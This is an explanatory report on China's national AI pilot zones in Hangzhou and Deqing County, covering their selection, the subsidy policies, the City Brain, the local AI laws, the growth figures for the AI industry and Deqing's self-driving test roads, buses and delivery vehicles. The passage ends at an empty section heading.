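# The national AI pilot zones in Hangzhou and Deqing County

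## What is a national AI pilot zone, and how were Hangzhou and Deqing chosen?

On 17 October 2019 China's Ministry of Science and Technology approved Hangzhou as a "National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone". Shenzhen, Hefei and Tianjin received the title the same day, as Hangzhou's English-language government website reported in *Hangzhou approved as pilot area for artificial intelligence* (2019). On 2 November the ministry added Deqing, a largely rural county north of Hangzhou. It was the first county in the scheme, according to *China promotes local AI pilot zones* (2020) by the state news agency Xinhua. A pilot zone is a city or county whose government has promised to use AI in real settings, test rules and funding for it, and study its effects on people. The ministry hopes to extend what works to the rest of the country.

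Hangzhou and Deqing are both in Zhejiang, the coastal province south of Shanghai. Hangzhou is the provincial capital and home to the technology companies Alibaba and NetEase. Deqing is a county close to Hangzhou but governed by Huzhou, the next city to the north. A Chinese "city" is a unit of government, not just a built-up area. Provinces are divided into prefecture-level cities such as Huzhou, each of which runs an urban core and the countryside around it. These cities are divided into counties, and counties into towns. A few large cities, including Hangzhou, rank half a step above the other prefecture-level cities, and four, including Beijing and Shanghai, rank with the provinces. According to HKTDC, Hong Kong's trade promotion body, Deqing covers 937 square kilometres, has a population of 650,000 and had an economic output of 53.7 billion yuan (about $7.7 billion) in 2019.

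### From the national plan to the guidelines

The scheme goes back to July, when China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its national AI strategy, the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, 2017). *智慧教育资讯* (2022), a newsletter from a Ministry of Education research base, reprints extracts. The cabinet wanted China's AI industry to be among the world's leaders and AI to be widely used in production, government and defence. It also warned that AI might change the structure of employment, invade privacy and upset law and ethics. Both the goals and the concerns carried over into the pilot zones, through which the science ministry asked local governments to help carry out the plan.

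The ministry set out the rules in its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019), dated 29 August and published a week later. It planned about 20 zones by 2023 and wanted them to fit existing regional strategies, such as the integration of the Yangtze River Delta, the area around Shanghai that includes both Hangzhou and Deqing.

The ministry had approved two zones before the guidelines, Beijing in February 2019 and Shanghai in May. LexisNexis summarises the approval letters as replies to applications from the city governments. The ministry approved Hangzhou seven weeks after the date on the guidelines and Deqing nine weeks after. This left little time for a local government to draft a plan, a province to review it and a panel of experts to judge it, so both governments had probably started work before the guidelines came out.

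### The four tasks

The guidelines give every zone the same four tasks, whatever its local speciality. The most visible is technology demonstration, which means using AI in a real setting, such as a road, hospital or farm, to show and improve what it can do. The ministry listed fifteen fields for this, from manufacturing and agriculture to housekeeping. Deqing, for example, opened 949.3 kilometres of test roads for self-driving cars on 25 October 2019, compared with 123 kilometres in Beijing and 124 in Shenzhen, according to *Delta region to build world-class information communication hub* (2019), an article on a Zhejiang government website. The roads may have helped Deqing get the title, but they cannot be a result of it, because they opened eight days before the ministry approved the county.

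In August 2022 the ministry announced support for ten kinds of AI demonstration setting, including smart farms, ports, mines, courts and self-driving, and said it would rely mainly on the pilot zones to build them (Xinhua, *科技部首批支持建设十个人工智能示范应用场景*, 2022). The zones and the provincial science departments nominate projects, and the ministry chooses among them and publicises those that meet its standard.

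A policy test is a local trial of rules, funding or institutions for AI, which other places can copy if it works. The ministry's list of subjects includes data protection, intellectual property, recruitment, taxation and social security. Hangzhou's subsidies fall under this heading, though a subsidy is a test only if someone checks what the money achieved. Dai, in *Hangzhou dangles up to 30 million yuan in AI subsidies*, described a package that included money for "shared and open AI platforms". Dozens of Chinese cities had issued AI policies in the preceding year, so subsidies for AI companies were not unusual.

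Infrastructure, which covers networks, data centres, computing power and the orderly release of public data, is the least experimental of the four. A typical example is the Yangtze River Delta's 5G network. China's three mobile carriers and the mast company China Tower were to invest more than 200 billion yuan in it by 2021, following a regional plan from 2016, three years before the first pilot zone.

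The remaining task, the AI social experiment, is a long-term study that records how AI affects people's behaviour, organisations, jobs and incomes. The idea came from academics. According to *智能社会研究*, a book from Tsinghua University Press, one of its authors and nine other scholars issued a public call for such experiments in spring 2019. By the end of August the ministry had written them into the guidelines. Su Jun of Tsinghua University and Huang Cui of Zhejiang University explained the reasoning in a newspaper article that December, which the Ministry of Education's research base reprints. They argued that AI had only just come into use and society had not yet locked itself into particular ways of using it, so researchers could watch the change from near its start and governments could still correct its course. Their model was the Hawthorne experiments, the American studies of factory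 workers about a century ago.

The 2019 guidelines don't explain how to run a social experiment. Instructions exist for a separate programme, the national bases for experiments in "intelligent social governance", which China's internet regulator and other departments named in 2021. These instructions are in the *智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）* (2025), guidelines on standards that the internet and market regulators released in June 2025, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. They set out three stages for an experiment, which a self-driving bus route can illustrate.

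1. Set-up. The organisers choose a technology and a setting, preferably one that already exists. They need three partners: one to run the setting (here the bus operator), one to do the research and one to supply the technology. The partners agree on a plan, a site, a budget and access to data. They also prepare for ethical risks, with a review where necessary and an emergency plan.
2. Measurement. The researchers turn a broad question, such as whether the buses change how people get about, into something they can count, such as the share of trips by each means of transport. They draw a sample and divide it into a group that has the technology and a control group that does not. Then they collect data through observation, questionnaires and digital records.
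3. Feedback. The partners turn the findings into technical standards or policy advice, evaluate how well the experiment itself went, and report to the departments concerned.

The control group matters most in this design, because without one nobody can separate the effect of the buses from everything else that changed in the same months. In practice, the term "social experiment" is sometimes used more loosely. Tong Lili, writing in the same education newsletter, applies it to a three-month trial of 100 educational apps at a primary school in Guangzhou and a middle school in Xiong'an. The testers scored the apps' logic, interface and performance under load. They did not score the pupils, and Tong describes no control group. The trial is a useful software test, but it would not show how AI affects schooling.

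It can also be unclear who is responsible when an experiment in a live setting goes wrong. Yu Ding and Li Zhengfeng (2024), in *智能社会实验*, call this a "responsibility gap" and argue that closing it has become urgent, because both the experiments and the AI systems they study have this problem.

### How a place became a zone

The local government first drafted a construction plan covering its existing strengths, its goals, the work it proposed and how it would carry that work out. The provincial government reviewed the plan and sent it to the science ministry. The ministry then convened experts to comment on it, mostly from two national committees that advise on AI strategy and AI governance, along with specialists from universities, research institutes and companies. The ministry made the final decision based on the experts' comments and the overall distribution of zones, and announced the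 result. Once approved, a zone had further duties, including reporting to the ministry every year.

The guidelines set four entry conditions for cities:

- universities with AI schools or institutes, strong research institutions and several high-level AI teams;
- a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) and related industries worth more than 20 billion, in a city that "in principle" already had a national high-tech or innovation zone;
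- good networks, data platforms and computing centres, with priority for cities that hosted one of the national open platforms for AI;
- a published AI plan, a special fund for AI, and a body or procedure within the local government to promote it.

These conditions favour places that were already ahead in AI. CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), a summary by a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the purpose as expanding the industry in cities where it "has already taken firm root". Hangzhou fitted easily. According to CSET, the ministry saw its strengths as its research, its industrial base and its range of settings for using AI. But a city that needed a large AI industry to be selected will go on to report one even without the title.

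Deqing qualified under a separate clause in the guidelines, which allowed "certain counties" to apply if they had clear advantages in the AI industry, good infrastructure, outstanding settings for applying AI, strong research and a record of turning research into products. The clause set no numerical thresholds, so the ministry could judge a county by its roads and farms as places to use AI rather than by its companies. Under the city thresholds, Deqing would have needed AI and related industries worth 25 billion yuan, nearly half of its entire output in 2019. The comparison is rough because Chinese governments often measure an industry by its sales, not by what it adds to output.

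The ministry included counties to find out how AI could lead a local economy and support "rural revitalisation", the national policy of raising incomes and services in the countryside. Cities were to test how it could strengthen an urban economy and improve city government. China Daily's *AI innovation to get big boost with pilot zones* (2019) makes the same distinction. For Deqing, the ministry singled out self-driving, smart farming and county government. A method that works in Hangzhou, with its big companies and universities, may be of little use to a county that has neither, and China has far more counties than large cities.

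The central government made the zones few concrete promises and mainly gave them a national title and permission to experiment. The ministry undertook to support them "through policies and resources", without naming a sum, to coordinate with other departments and to publicise good practice. Local governments had to increase their own investment, write supporting policies and bring in companies, while the province supervised. CSET lists financial support among the benefits that zones receive from central and local government, but the guidelines explicitly require only local governments to put in more money.

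### A second scheme with a similar name

Hangzhou also holds another national AI title, which is easily confused with this one. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs its own zones "for the innovation and application of AI", or application zones. It named Shanghai's Pudong New Area first, in May 2019, followed by Shenzhen and a joint zone in Jinan and Qingdao, according to EqualOcean's *Jinan-Qingdao and Shenzhen to Build AI Application Pilot Zone after Shanghai*. In February 2021 it added Hangzhou and four others, bringing the total to eight. Xinhua's *China supports establishment of five new national pilot zones for AI application* (2021), for example, uses the other scheme's name for the application zones in its English headline.

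The industry ministry's application zones focus mainly on industry. The ministry set three goals for Pudong: a cluster of AI companies, wider use of AI in sectors such as manufacturing and finance, and a system to support innovation. It asked Hangzhou to extend the use of AI in city management, manufacturing and finance. This overlaps with the technology demonstrations in pilot zones, but only the science ministry's scheme includes social experiments. The date is usually the quickest way to tell the titles apart, since Hangzhou became a pilot zone in 2019 and an application zone in 2021.

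Deqing was not among the eight application zones, but the industry ministry has named it a national pilot area for connected vehicles, which exchange data with roads and with each other. China Daily's *Deqing gets green light to pilot IoV* (2023), a paid article, announced this title in April 2023.

### How far the scheme grew

The science ministry approved pilot zones in batches until late 2021.

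| Date of approval | Places | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2019 | Beijing | 1 |
| 22 May 2019 | Shanghai | 2 |
| 17 October 2019 | Hangzhou, Hefei, Shenzhen, Tianjin | 6 |
| 2 November 2019 | Deqing County | 7 |
| 23 January 2020 | Chengdu, Chongqing, Jinan, Xi'an | 11 |
| 3 September 2020 | Guangzhou, Wuhan | 13 |
| 24 March 2021 | Suzhou, Changsha | 15 |
| 13 November 2021 | Zhengzhou, Shenyang, Harbin | 18 |

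Some sources give later dates because the ministry did not always publish its letters immediately. It announced Hangzhou's approval after one day and Deqing's after three, but CSET found that the four letters from January 2020 did not go online until 9 March.

Official figures for the number of zones differ. In early December 2021, the vice-minister Li Meng said that China had built 17, according to Xinhua's *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021), although 18 had been approved by then. Li may have been counting only cities. Xinhua's *China expands new-generation AI pilot dev zones to Suzhou and Changsha* (2021) had reported 14 cities and one county that March, and the three cities approved in November would make 17 cities. In May 2023, the minister, Wang Zhigang, gave the figure as 18 in a speech covered by Asia News Network's *China plans 18 AI hubs to spur socioeconomic development*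 (2023). The word "plans" in the headline is wrong, because Wang was describing zones that the country had already supported.

The 18 pilot zones were close to the "about 20" that the guidelines called for. The ministry had also intended to select several counties, but Deqing was still the only one.

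## What was Hangzhou asked to test, and what did it do?

In its approval letter of October 2019, the science ministry asked Hangzhou to step up basic research on AI, develop key technologies and update how it promotes the industry. The ministry also wanted Hangzhou to lead the digital transformation of Zhejiang and contribute to the integration of the Yangtze River Delta. The city set the numerical targets itself, and its summary, *Hangzhou approved as pilot area for artificial intelligence*, gives none.

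### The plan of November 2019

Hangzhou presented its plan on 28 November, six weeks after the approval. The Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou releases guidelines on boosting AI development* describes eight measures, including more basic research, training and technological research, and support for industry. Zhejiang University, Westlake University and the research institute Zhejiang Lab were to build centres for AI and brain science. The city would apply AI in health care, education, finance, transport, commerce, environmental protection, agriculture and the courts. Pan Honghua, a deputy director of the city's science bureau, said AI would be vital to the 2022 Asian Games, which the organisers later moved to 2023 because of the pandemic.

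The main aim was to lead Chinese cities in both AI technology and the AI industry by 2023. The city's account gives no measure for this, and Hangzhou later treated the aim as not yet achieved. In September 2026 the mayor, Du Xuliang, told a press conference that the city was putting all its effort into becoming the country's leading city for AI innovation, according to *浙江省杭州市、今年上半期のAI中核産業の売上高が2705億元に* (2026), an article in the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online (人民網日本語版).

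The recruitment targets were easier to check. Hangzhou wanted to bring in 40 AI specialists, 1,000 high-level researchers and 5,000 skilled technicians from around the world by 2023, according to Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou continues efforts to become artificial intelligence hub*. These targets were ambitious because the city had about 7,000 people working in AI at the time, a figure given in Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou's advantages in elevating AI industry*.

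Companies wanted places to try out their products. Qiu Jianping, who chaired the Zhejiang Artificial Intelligence Union, called for more real-life trials and asked whether the city could put driverless delivery vehicles into 100 residential communities.

### Who could claim the subsidies

The policy that provided the money ran from 13 January 2020 to the end of 2023. 斯百德产业政策研究院 (2022), a research institute for industrial policy, reprints it in a collection of documents from 17 pilot zones. Companies, universities and research institutes in Hangzhou could apply, and the main grants covered part of their spending.

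| Type of project | Share of the cost | Maximum, in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Research on key AI technologies | 20% of research spending | 5 million |
| AI chips, core algorithms and operating systems, on the recommendation of the city's expert committee | Not stated separately | 20 million |
| Open service platforms with more than 5 million yuan invested and good results for industry | 30% of hardware and software | 5 million |
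| Shared research platforms | 50% of new research equipment | 30 million |
| Uses of AI in a real setting, total cost up to 15 million yuan | Up to 20% | 3 million |
| Uses of AI in a real setting, total cost above 15 million yuan | Up to 20% | 10 million |

The 30 million yuan ceiling that Dai reported therefore applied only to shared research platforms, and an applicant had to buy 60 million yuan of equipment to receive the full amount. Dai's article gives the same ceiling for computing hardware, core algorithms and operating systems, but the policy allowed 20 million for those. The city's report on the November conference mentions awards of up to 10 million yuan for research teams, but the policy that took effect in January allowed 5 million, with separate negotiations for top scientists.

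Most grants repaid a share of spending, so they suited organisations that already had money. The policy tried to help younger companies with an angel investment fund for AI start-ups and a rule that let government bodies be the first buyers of qualifying new products. It also promised companies access to public data and places to train and test their systems. In December 2020 the city added an AI sub-fund to its venture capital fund and explicitly linked this to building the pilot zone. The city's science bureau (杭州市科学技术局) includes the text in its 2024 collection of the city's innovation policies, *杭州市科技创新政策选编（2024）*.

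The city promised regular reports on AI development, but the package was weaker as a policy test because it did not provide for comparing companies that received money with similar ones that did not.

### From equipment grants to computing vouchers

Hangzhou issued a general AI policy in 2023, which the science bureau's collection lists, and another package in July 2024. The 2024 package began with the cost of computing power for training and running large AI models, which had become much more important since 2020. The *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), the city's measures for the whole AI supply chain, raised the budget for "computing vouchers" to 250 million yuan a year. A company that rents computing power from an approved centre can get back up to 30% of the contract if it uses Chinese-made computing facilities or builds on a registered multimodal model, one that handles several kinds of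 data, such as text and images. Other facilities qualify for up to 20%. The usual limit is 8 million yuan per company per year.

The office in charge had also changed. The science bureau had run the 2020 policy, whereas the 2024 measures came under the economy and information technology bureau, whose work corresponds to the industry ministry's. The measures don't mention the pilot zone, but the science bureau's August 2024 collection still listed the 2019 pilot-zone plan among the city's important innovation policies.

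In June 2025 the city announced another 17 initiatives and 20 supporting policies, with grants of up to 50 million yuan per project. According to China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025), the vouchers would be worth 10 billion yuan over four years, and companies could combine subsidies to cover up to 60% of their costs. The 10 billion figure may be a translation error, because four years at the 2024 rate come to 1 billion yuan, which is written in Chinese as "10" followed by the character for a hundred million.

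Districts within Hangzhou have their own subsidy programmes. West Lake district paid out more than 300 million yuan in AI subsidies from all levels of government in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to Hangzhou Daily's *“算力券”“模型券”精准滴灌* (2026). One recipient, the weather-forecasting company 米塔碳, received 1.47 million yuan in computing vouchers in 2025. Its model now updates its forecasts 24 times a day, up from four. The voucher presumably made the work cheaper, but the company might have done it anyway.

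*中国（杭州）人工智能小镇澎湃“AI第一城”核心动能* (Wang Peiqi, 2026) reports that Future Sci-Tech City, a development area in Yuhang district, paid companies more than 1.8 billion yuan in 2025. That sum covers industrial support in general, not only AI, but it is seven times the city's annual voucher budget in the 2024 measures. Any estimate of the pilot zone's effect on Hangzhou's companies would have to separate it from the effect of this district money.

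### The City Brain

The best-known use of AI in Hangzhou's government, the City Brain, is older than the pilot zone. The city and Alibaba launched it in 2016 to manage traffic. It uses video from road cameras and position data from vehicles to estimate traffic flow and adjust signal timing. It also alerts the traffic police to accidents and jams, and officers decide how to respond. It can turn lights green along an ambulance's route.

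Alibaba, which built the system and sells similar ones to other cities, reported that traffic moved about 15% faster in a test area in Xiaoshan district and that ambulances took about half as long to arrive. A before-and-after comparison without a control group of similar junctions can't show how much of the change came from new metro lines or limits on car use.

The City Brain predated the pilot zone and had already spread from traffic to services such as parking and hospital payments by 2019. The designation gave it a more formal place in AI policy. The 2020 subsidy policy made it the centrepiece of the city's AI demonstrations, alongside "future communities", a type of planned neighbourhood, and the Asian Games. In December 2020 the city set a target of 30 industry-specific AI demonstration projects by 2025, in fields including city government, security, manufacturing and medicine.

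### The health code

Hangzhou introduced its health code on 11 February 2020, four months after it became a pilot zone. Residents entered their health and travel details in Alipay, the payment app run by Alibaba's affiliate Ant, and received a green, yellow or red code. A green code let them move around the city, a yellow code meant up to seven days of quarantine, and a red code meant 14. Guards checked the codes at housing compounds and transport stops. Other Chinese cities soon adopted similar systems.

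In May 2020 the city's health commission proposed a permanent version that would give each resident a score out of 100 based on medical records and habits such as exercise, drinking, smoking and sleep. Many people objected online that this would invade their privacy and could lead to discrimination, for example by employers. The commission replied that the score was only a design idea and that there were no plans to introduce it.

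The code seems to have been part of the city's response to the pandemic rather than the pilot zone. The subsidy policy took effect a month before the code appeared and doesn't mention any such code. The city's December 2020 policy discusses both the pilot zone and the City Brain, and names a different code, for skilled workers, but doesn't mention this one.

The health code quickly changed how millions of people lived, so it could still have been a good subject for an AI social experiment, but the city introduced it everywhere at once during an emergency, which left no control group within Hangzhou. The city's subsidy policy covers social experiments in a single sentence, which supports experiments in places that use AI, to explore new methods of government, but sets no subject, budget or deadline. The plan for the pilot zone in Hefei, which 斯百德产业政策研究院 reprints in the same collection, is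 more specific. Hefei chose smart manufacturing, education and care for the elderly as settings and made five city bureaus responsible.

### Local AI laws

Hangzhou's legislature can pass local laws with the province's approval, and it has used this power for AI more than once. Its law on the City Brain, which took effect in March 2021, gave the platform a legal basis more than four years after the first traffic trials.

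A law on testing and using connected vehicles followed in May 2024. In June 2025 the city issued detailed rules under it, the *杭州市智能网联车辆创新应用管理实施办法* (2025). The rules apply to cars at level 3 and above, which can drive themselves under certain conditions, and to driverless vehicles with special functions, such as delivery. The city's industry, police and transport departments oversee them together, while the postal authority supervises courier companies that use driverless vehicles. Qiu had asked for this kind of trial. By October 2026, according to Wang, delivery vehicles from the cluster around Hangzhou's AI Town, a business park in Yuhang, were operating regularly at several hundred universities.

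A law promoting "embodied intelligence" robots, meaning AI systems with a physical body, came into force in May 2026. In the Hangzhou Daily article *2116亿元背后的“量”与“质”*, Liu Jinyang (2026) describes it as China's first local law devoted to such robots. It covers research, infrastructure, industry, uses and safety. A national test base for the same technology opened in Hangzhou that month.

These laws are the clearest cases of local rule-making on AI in Hangzhou, and other cities can copy them, but it is harder to show that they came from the pilot zone. The vehicle rules, for example, cite as their basis the city's own law and documents from the industry ministry and other central departments. The industry ministry had its own programme for connected vehicles, so Hangzhou could have passed such a law without the pilot-zone title from the science ministry.

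In 2026 China began a pilot programme for reviewing the ethics of AI, starting in provincial-level regions that have application zones, according to China Daily's *Pilot AI boundaries leave room for innovation* (2026). Zhejiang meets this condition because Hangzhou also holds the national title of AI application zone, though China Daily's introduction to the programme doesn't list the regions taking part.

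### How much did the industry grow?

Hangzhou had 212 AI companies "above a designated size" in 2019, with combined revenue of 115.8 billion yuan, up 16.9% on the year before. "Designated size" is a threshold in Chinese statistics, usually based on annual sales, that excludes small companies. By 2026 the figures were several times larger, but some of the figures cited are targets, and others conflict with each other.

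| Period | Revenue of Hangzhou's AI industry, in yuan | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 115.8 billion | Reported by the city |
| 2025 | 250 billion | Target set in December 2020 |
| 2025 | Over 390 billion | Target set in June 2025 |
| 2025 | About 440 to 460 billion | Estimate from the 2026 figures |
| First half of 2026 | 211.6 billion or 270.5 billion | Conflicting reports |
| 2026 | Over 550 billion | Target set in early 2026 |

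Hangzhou probably met its 2025 revenue target of 390 billion yuan, based on two rough estimates. Liu reports that the city aimed for revenue above 550 billion yuan in 2026 and growth of at least 20%, which implies about 458 billion in 2025. The second estimate starts from the 270.5 billion that 人民網日本語版 reported for the first half of 2026. Removing a year's growth at 23.4%, the rate in Liu's article, and doubling the result gives about 440 billion for 2025.

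The two figures for the first half of 2026 probably cover different periods. Liu gives 211.6 billion yuan, which is only 38% of the target for the year. The provincial broadcaster's half-year report on Zhejiang, 中国蓝新闻's *浙江经济半年报* (2026), used data for January to May. If Hangzhou Daily did the same, the two city figures are consistent, at 42 billion yuan a month over five months and 45 billion a month over six.

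The comparison with 2019 is less reliable. Both the old and the new figures leave out small companies, but the recent ones refer to the "core AI industry", a term also used in the *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025 年版）*, the April 2025 draft of that year's plan, while the city's English-language pages on 2019 refer only to "AI companies". Those pages are also inconsistent. One attributes 2,173 new patents to the 212 AI companies, and another attributes the same number to 523 "large-scale companies". The 2020 subsidy policy promised a new system of AI statistics for the city, so the way of counting may have changed soon after 2019.

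To reach 458 billion yuan by 2025, revenue would have had to grow by about 26% a year for six years, somewhat faster than the 16.9% growth in 2019 or the 23.4% in early 2026. Such growth is possible, especially after the boom in large language models, but part of the increase may come from officials classing more companies as AI companies.

Hangzhou's AI revenue is more useful for following the city from one recent year to the next than for ranking it against other places, because local and national governments must be counting different things. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, put China's whole core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Zhejiang alone reported about 680 billion, according to 环球网's *财经聚焦·地方两会经济“拼”图*, a survey of provincial government reports. Shanghai Municipal Government's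 *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) estimated the city's AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan. Together, Zhejiang and Shanghai would account for the entire national total, leaving nothing for Beijing or Shenzhen.

Growth within Hangzhou is still large. According to Wang, the area around the AI Town had core AI revenue of 115.5 billion yuan in 2025, almost exactly what the whole city had reported for 2019. Yuhang opened the town in 2017, two years before the designation. *拿下全省人工智能产业核心区* (Bai Yun and Duan Guosha, 2026) attributes the district's rise over nine years to its early start, its laboratories and its investment in computing and data. It lists only provincial AI industry titles and does not mention the pilot zone.

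China Daily's *Zhejiang AI industry posts strong first quarter growth* links the province's gains to the "six little dragons", a group of well-known new Hangzhou companies that includes the AI developer DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree, but it does not connect their success to pilot-zone subsidies. The rest of Zhejiang is also growing quickly. Zheng Yali (2026), in *开放场景“练兵”，AI产业加速成势*, reports that core AI revenue across the province rose by 26.9% to 582.9 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026. Hangzhou accounts for much of that total, but its growth of 23.4% earlier in the year was almost the same as the province's 23.6% for January to May.

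## What was Deqing asked to test, and what did it do?

The science ministry asked Deqing to work on self-driving, smart farming and the use of AI in county government. According to Xinhua, the ministry's approval letter of November 2019 also asked the county to improve its AI infrastructure, promote ethical norms and offer "a county-level example for AI governance". CSET lists all three fields as existing strengths of Deqing, so the ministry was largely asking the county to continue work it had already begun.

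Most public information on the results comes from the county itself. Several English articles on China Daily's Huzhou pages are labelled "Advertorial", meaning someone paid for them, and their photographs come from local government social media accounts. The articles are useful for dates and equipment, but less useful for judging how well the equipment works.

### A county that makes maps

Deqing could compete with large cities because it already had a mapping industry. China Daily's *Deqing geographic information town* (2019), published three months before the approval, reported more than 200 companies in a business district built for the industry. They worked on sensors, drones, data storage and satellite images. Much of the county's research strength came from outside institutions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Wuhan University and Zhejiang University had all opened branches or centres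 in the town. Deqing is also close to Shanghai and Hangzhou, and in November 2018 it hosted the first United Nations World Geospatial Information Congress.

A self-driving car has to determine which lane it is in, but an ordinary satellite receiver can be wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane. Ground stations at known positions can measure the error and send corrections that reduce it to centimetres. The car then compares its position with a detailed map of lane edges, kerbs and signs, and with what its cameras and laser sensors detect. The map also covers what the sensors can't yet detect, such as a junction beyond a bend. Deqing's companies work on both the maps and the positioning, using Beidou, China's equivalent of GPS.

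By August 2025, Deqing's geospatial industry had grown to over 400 companies and was worth nearly 10 billion yuan ($1.39 billion), according to China Daily's *Deqing pioneers China's geospatial industry on global stage* (2025), an advertorial. A local laboratory had just released an AI model that builds three-dimensional maps from limited data, and the county was developing live maps for drones.

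Huzhou Municipal Government's *Huzhou's Future Industry Pilot Zone Rated 'Excellent' in Provincial Evaluation* reports that Zhejiang province has rated Deqing's zone for satellite positioning and mapping "excellent". This is a provincial "future industry" zone, separate from the science ministry's scheme. The city counts 32 core companies and more than 40 associated ones there, far below 400, presumably because it uses a narrower definition. The city doesn't explain how the province reached the rating.

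### From simulation to the open road

Deqing announced its self-driving programme on 15 June 2019, more than four months before the county became a pilot zone. Yicai Global's *Zhejiang Province to Build China's First County-Level Driverless Test Zone* describes plans for a closed track, at least 900 kilometres of open test roads and a large investment fund. China Mobile was to bring 5G to the county's towns in 2019 and villages in 2020 to support the tests.

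Deqing wanted to offer companies virtual, closed and open testing, according to *智能公交上路*, an early 2024 notice from Zhejiang's transport department. In a virtual test, the driving software runs on a computer and receives recorded or invented traffic in place of live sensor data. Engineers can replay a rare event, such as a child running out from behind a parked car, thousands of times with small changes. This requires a large stock of realistic situations. In September 2022 Alibaba's cloud business and the self-driving company Haomo.AI released a database of such situations, according to the China Daily advertorial on the connected-vehicle area. The advertorial names Anji, another county in Huzhou, as their partner, but this may be a mistake for Deqing, which the rest of the piece is about.

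A closed track exposes a real car to staged hazards with no other traffic around. Deqing's track began operating on 25 October, according to MarkLines' *Deqing County of Zhejiang issues province's first road transport operation licenses*. The year was almost certainly 2019, since the county opened its test roads on 25 October that year. The track can test cars that rely entirely on their own sensors and cars that also receive data from the road.

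The original plan allowed only 11.5 hectares for the track. A car at 140 kilometres per hour would cross a square of that size, about 340 metres wide, in nine seconds. The county has therefore been building an extension with a long straight for tests at up to that speed. Huzhou Municipal Government's *"Smart Vehicles" Got "New Testing Ground"* reports that workers were then laying the last of the asphalt and expected to finish by the end of that month.

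Use of public roads comes last, and the rules divide it into stages too. In 2025 Nanxun, a district of Huzhou, published the *南浔区智能网联车辆道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（试行）*, which drew on Huzhou's 2024 citywide rules. The Nanxun rules distinguish between road tests, demonstrations in which vehicles carry people or goods, and commercial trials. They cover cars at automation levels 3 and 4, and small vehicles without cabs that do jobs such as delivery or street cleaning. The small vehicles may not exceed 25 kilometres per hour or use motor-vehicle lanes. Deqing is also part of Huzhou, so similar distinctions probably apply there.

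In October 2019, Deqing opened 949.3 kilometres of road for companies to test on, or about one kilometre for every square kilometre of the county. This figure doesn't measure how much testing companies did or how many of the roads had sensors.

Deqing's early lead over Beijing and Shenzhen in road length didn't last. Its total was still 949.3 kilometres in early 2024. Shanghai had opened 5,238.82 kilometres by the end of 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026). AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues more than 20,000 intelligent connected vehicle test licenses* (2026) puts the national total at more than 57,000 kilometres. It also reports over 220 million kilometres of test driving, which is a better measure of activity than road length, but Deqing's accounts include no comparable figure.

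| Plan | Later report |
|---|---|
| Closed track complete in September 2019 | In operation from 25 October, almost certainly 2019 |
| At least 900 km of test roads by the end of 2019 | 949.3 km on 25 October 2019 |
| All the county's main roads open by the end of 2020 | Still 949.3 km in early 2024 |
| Fund of at least 5 billion yuan | Fund of 1 billion yuan, reported in January 2024 |
| More than 150 km of equipped roads by 2025 | No result reported |
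| Demonstrations in at least ten settings by 2025 | 18 applications listed in early 2024, with no count of those in use |

The two funds may be separate, so the smaller figure does not prove that the county cut its plans. Deqing had also promised 150 kilometres of equipped roads and a traffic control system, modelled on a "city brain" like Hangzhou's, by 2025, but it is unclear whether it built either. The local reports from 2024 and 2025 give no accident figures, so it is impossible to tell from them how safely the vehicles drove.

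### Buses, parcels and a chatbot

Six small buses began running in the mapping district on 30 December 2023. Each carries about nine passengers and has a range of about 180 kilometres, and departures are every half hour, according to China Daily's *6 unmanned buses begin operations in Deqing* (2024), an advertorial. At that frequency, a single route could carry only about 18 people an hour in each direction. The article describes the buses as the first commercial service in the connected-vehicle area but gives neither a fare nor a passenger count. It also calls them "unmanned", whereas the Chinese notice from the transport department refers to "intelligent driving" buses for a scenic area, so there may have been a safety operator on board.

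Driverless delivery vehicles followed in 2024. A courier loads the parcels and sets the destination in an app, and someone at the other end scans a code to open the door. Each vehicle can carry a tonne and, according to a Deqing postal official, deliver more than 5,000 parcels a day. China Daily's *Unmanned delivery vehicles revolutionize express services in Deqing* (2024), another advertorial, reports that Deqing had five vehicles on four routes that August, still in the "debugging phase". The postal authority planned to have about ten by the end of the year.

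In February 2025 a local company and Alibaba Cloud added DeepSeek's language model to the platform that manages Deqing's connected vehicles. The model is meant to answer car companies' questions about test procedures and required documents, according to China Daily's *Huzhou integrates DeepSeek into intelligent driving industry* (2025), which is also an advertorial. This could save companies time on paperwork, but the article does not describe the model controlling vehicles or traffic.

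Deqing's driving projects also belong to at least three other national programmes, so it is difficult to credit any of this to the pilot zone. The transport department presents the buses as part of Deqing's trial as a "smart mobility" county under China's national transport strategy. China Daily credits them to the industry ministry's connected-vehicle area, which dates from 2023. Neither account mentions the science ministry's pilot zone.

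The industry ministry's 2023 assignment was similar to the one Deqing already had. The county was to coordinate connected vehicles with 5G and city services, develop Beidou-based maps for self-driving, and write measures that other places could copy. In 2024 the ministry chose Hangzhou, Deqing and the nearby city of Tongxiang for a joint trial of a "vehicle-road-cloud" system, according to China Daily's *Tongxiang chosen as pilot city for integrated vehicle-road-cloud system* (2024). In this kind of system, vehicles and roadside equipment share data through a central computing platform, which can warn a driver or a car about something out of sight.

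Tongxiang's draft rules for the joint trial, the *桐乡市智能网联汽车道路测试和示范应用管理实施方案（试行）*, require test vehicles to connect to a city platform and progress from simple, low-risk tests to harder ones. The trial also aims to coordinate policy across the three places. In *融通车路城 智绘新图景*, China Mobile, which builds such systems, described 2026 as the final year of the first group of these trials, so official results may not be out yet.

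### How a village map works

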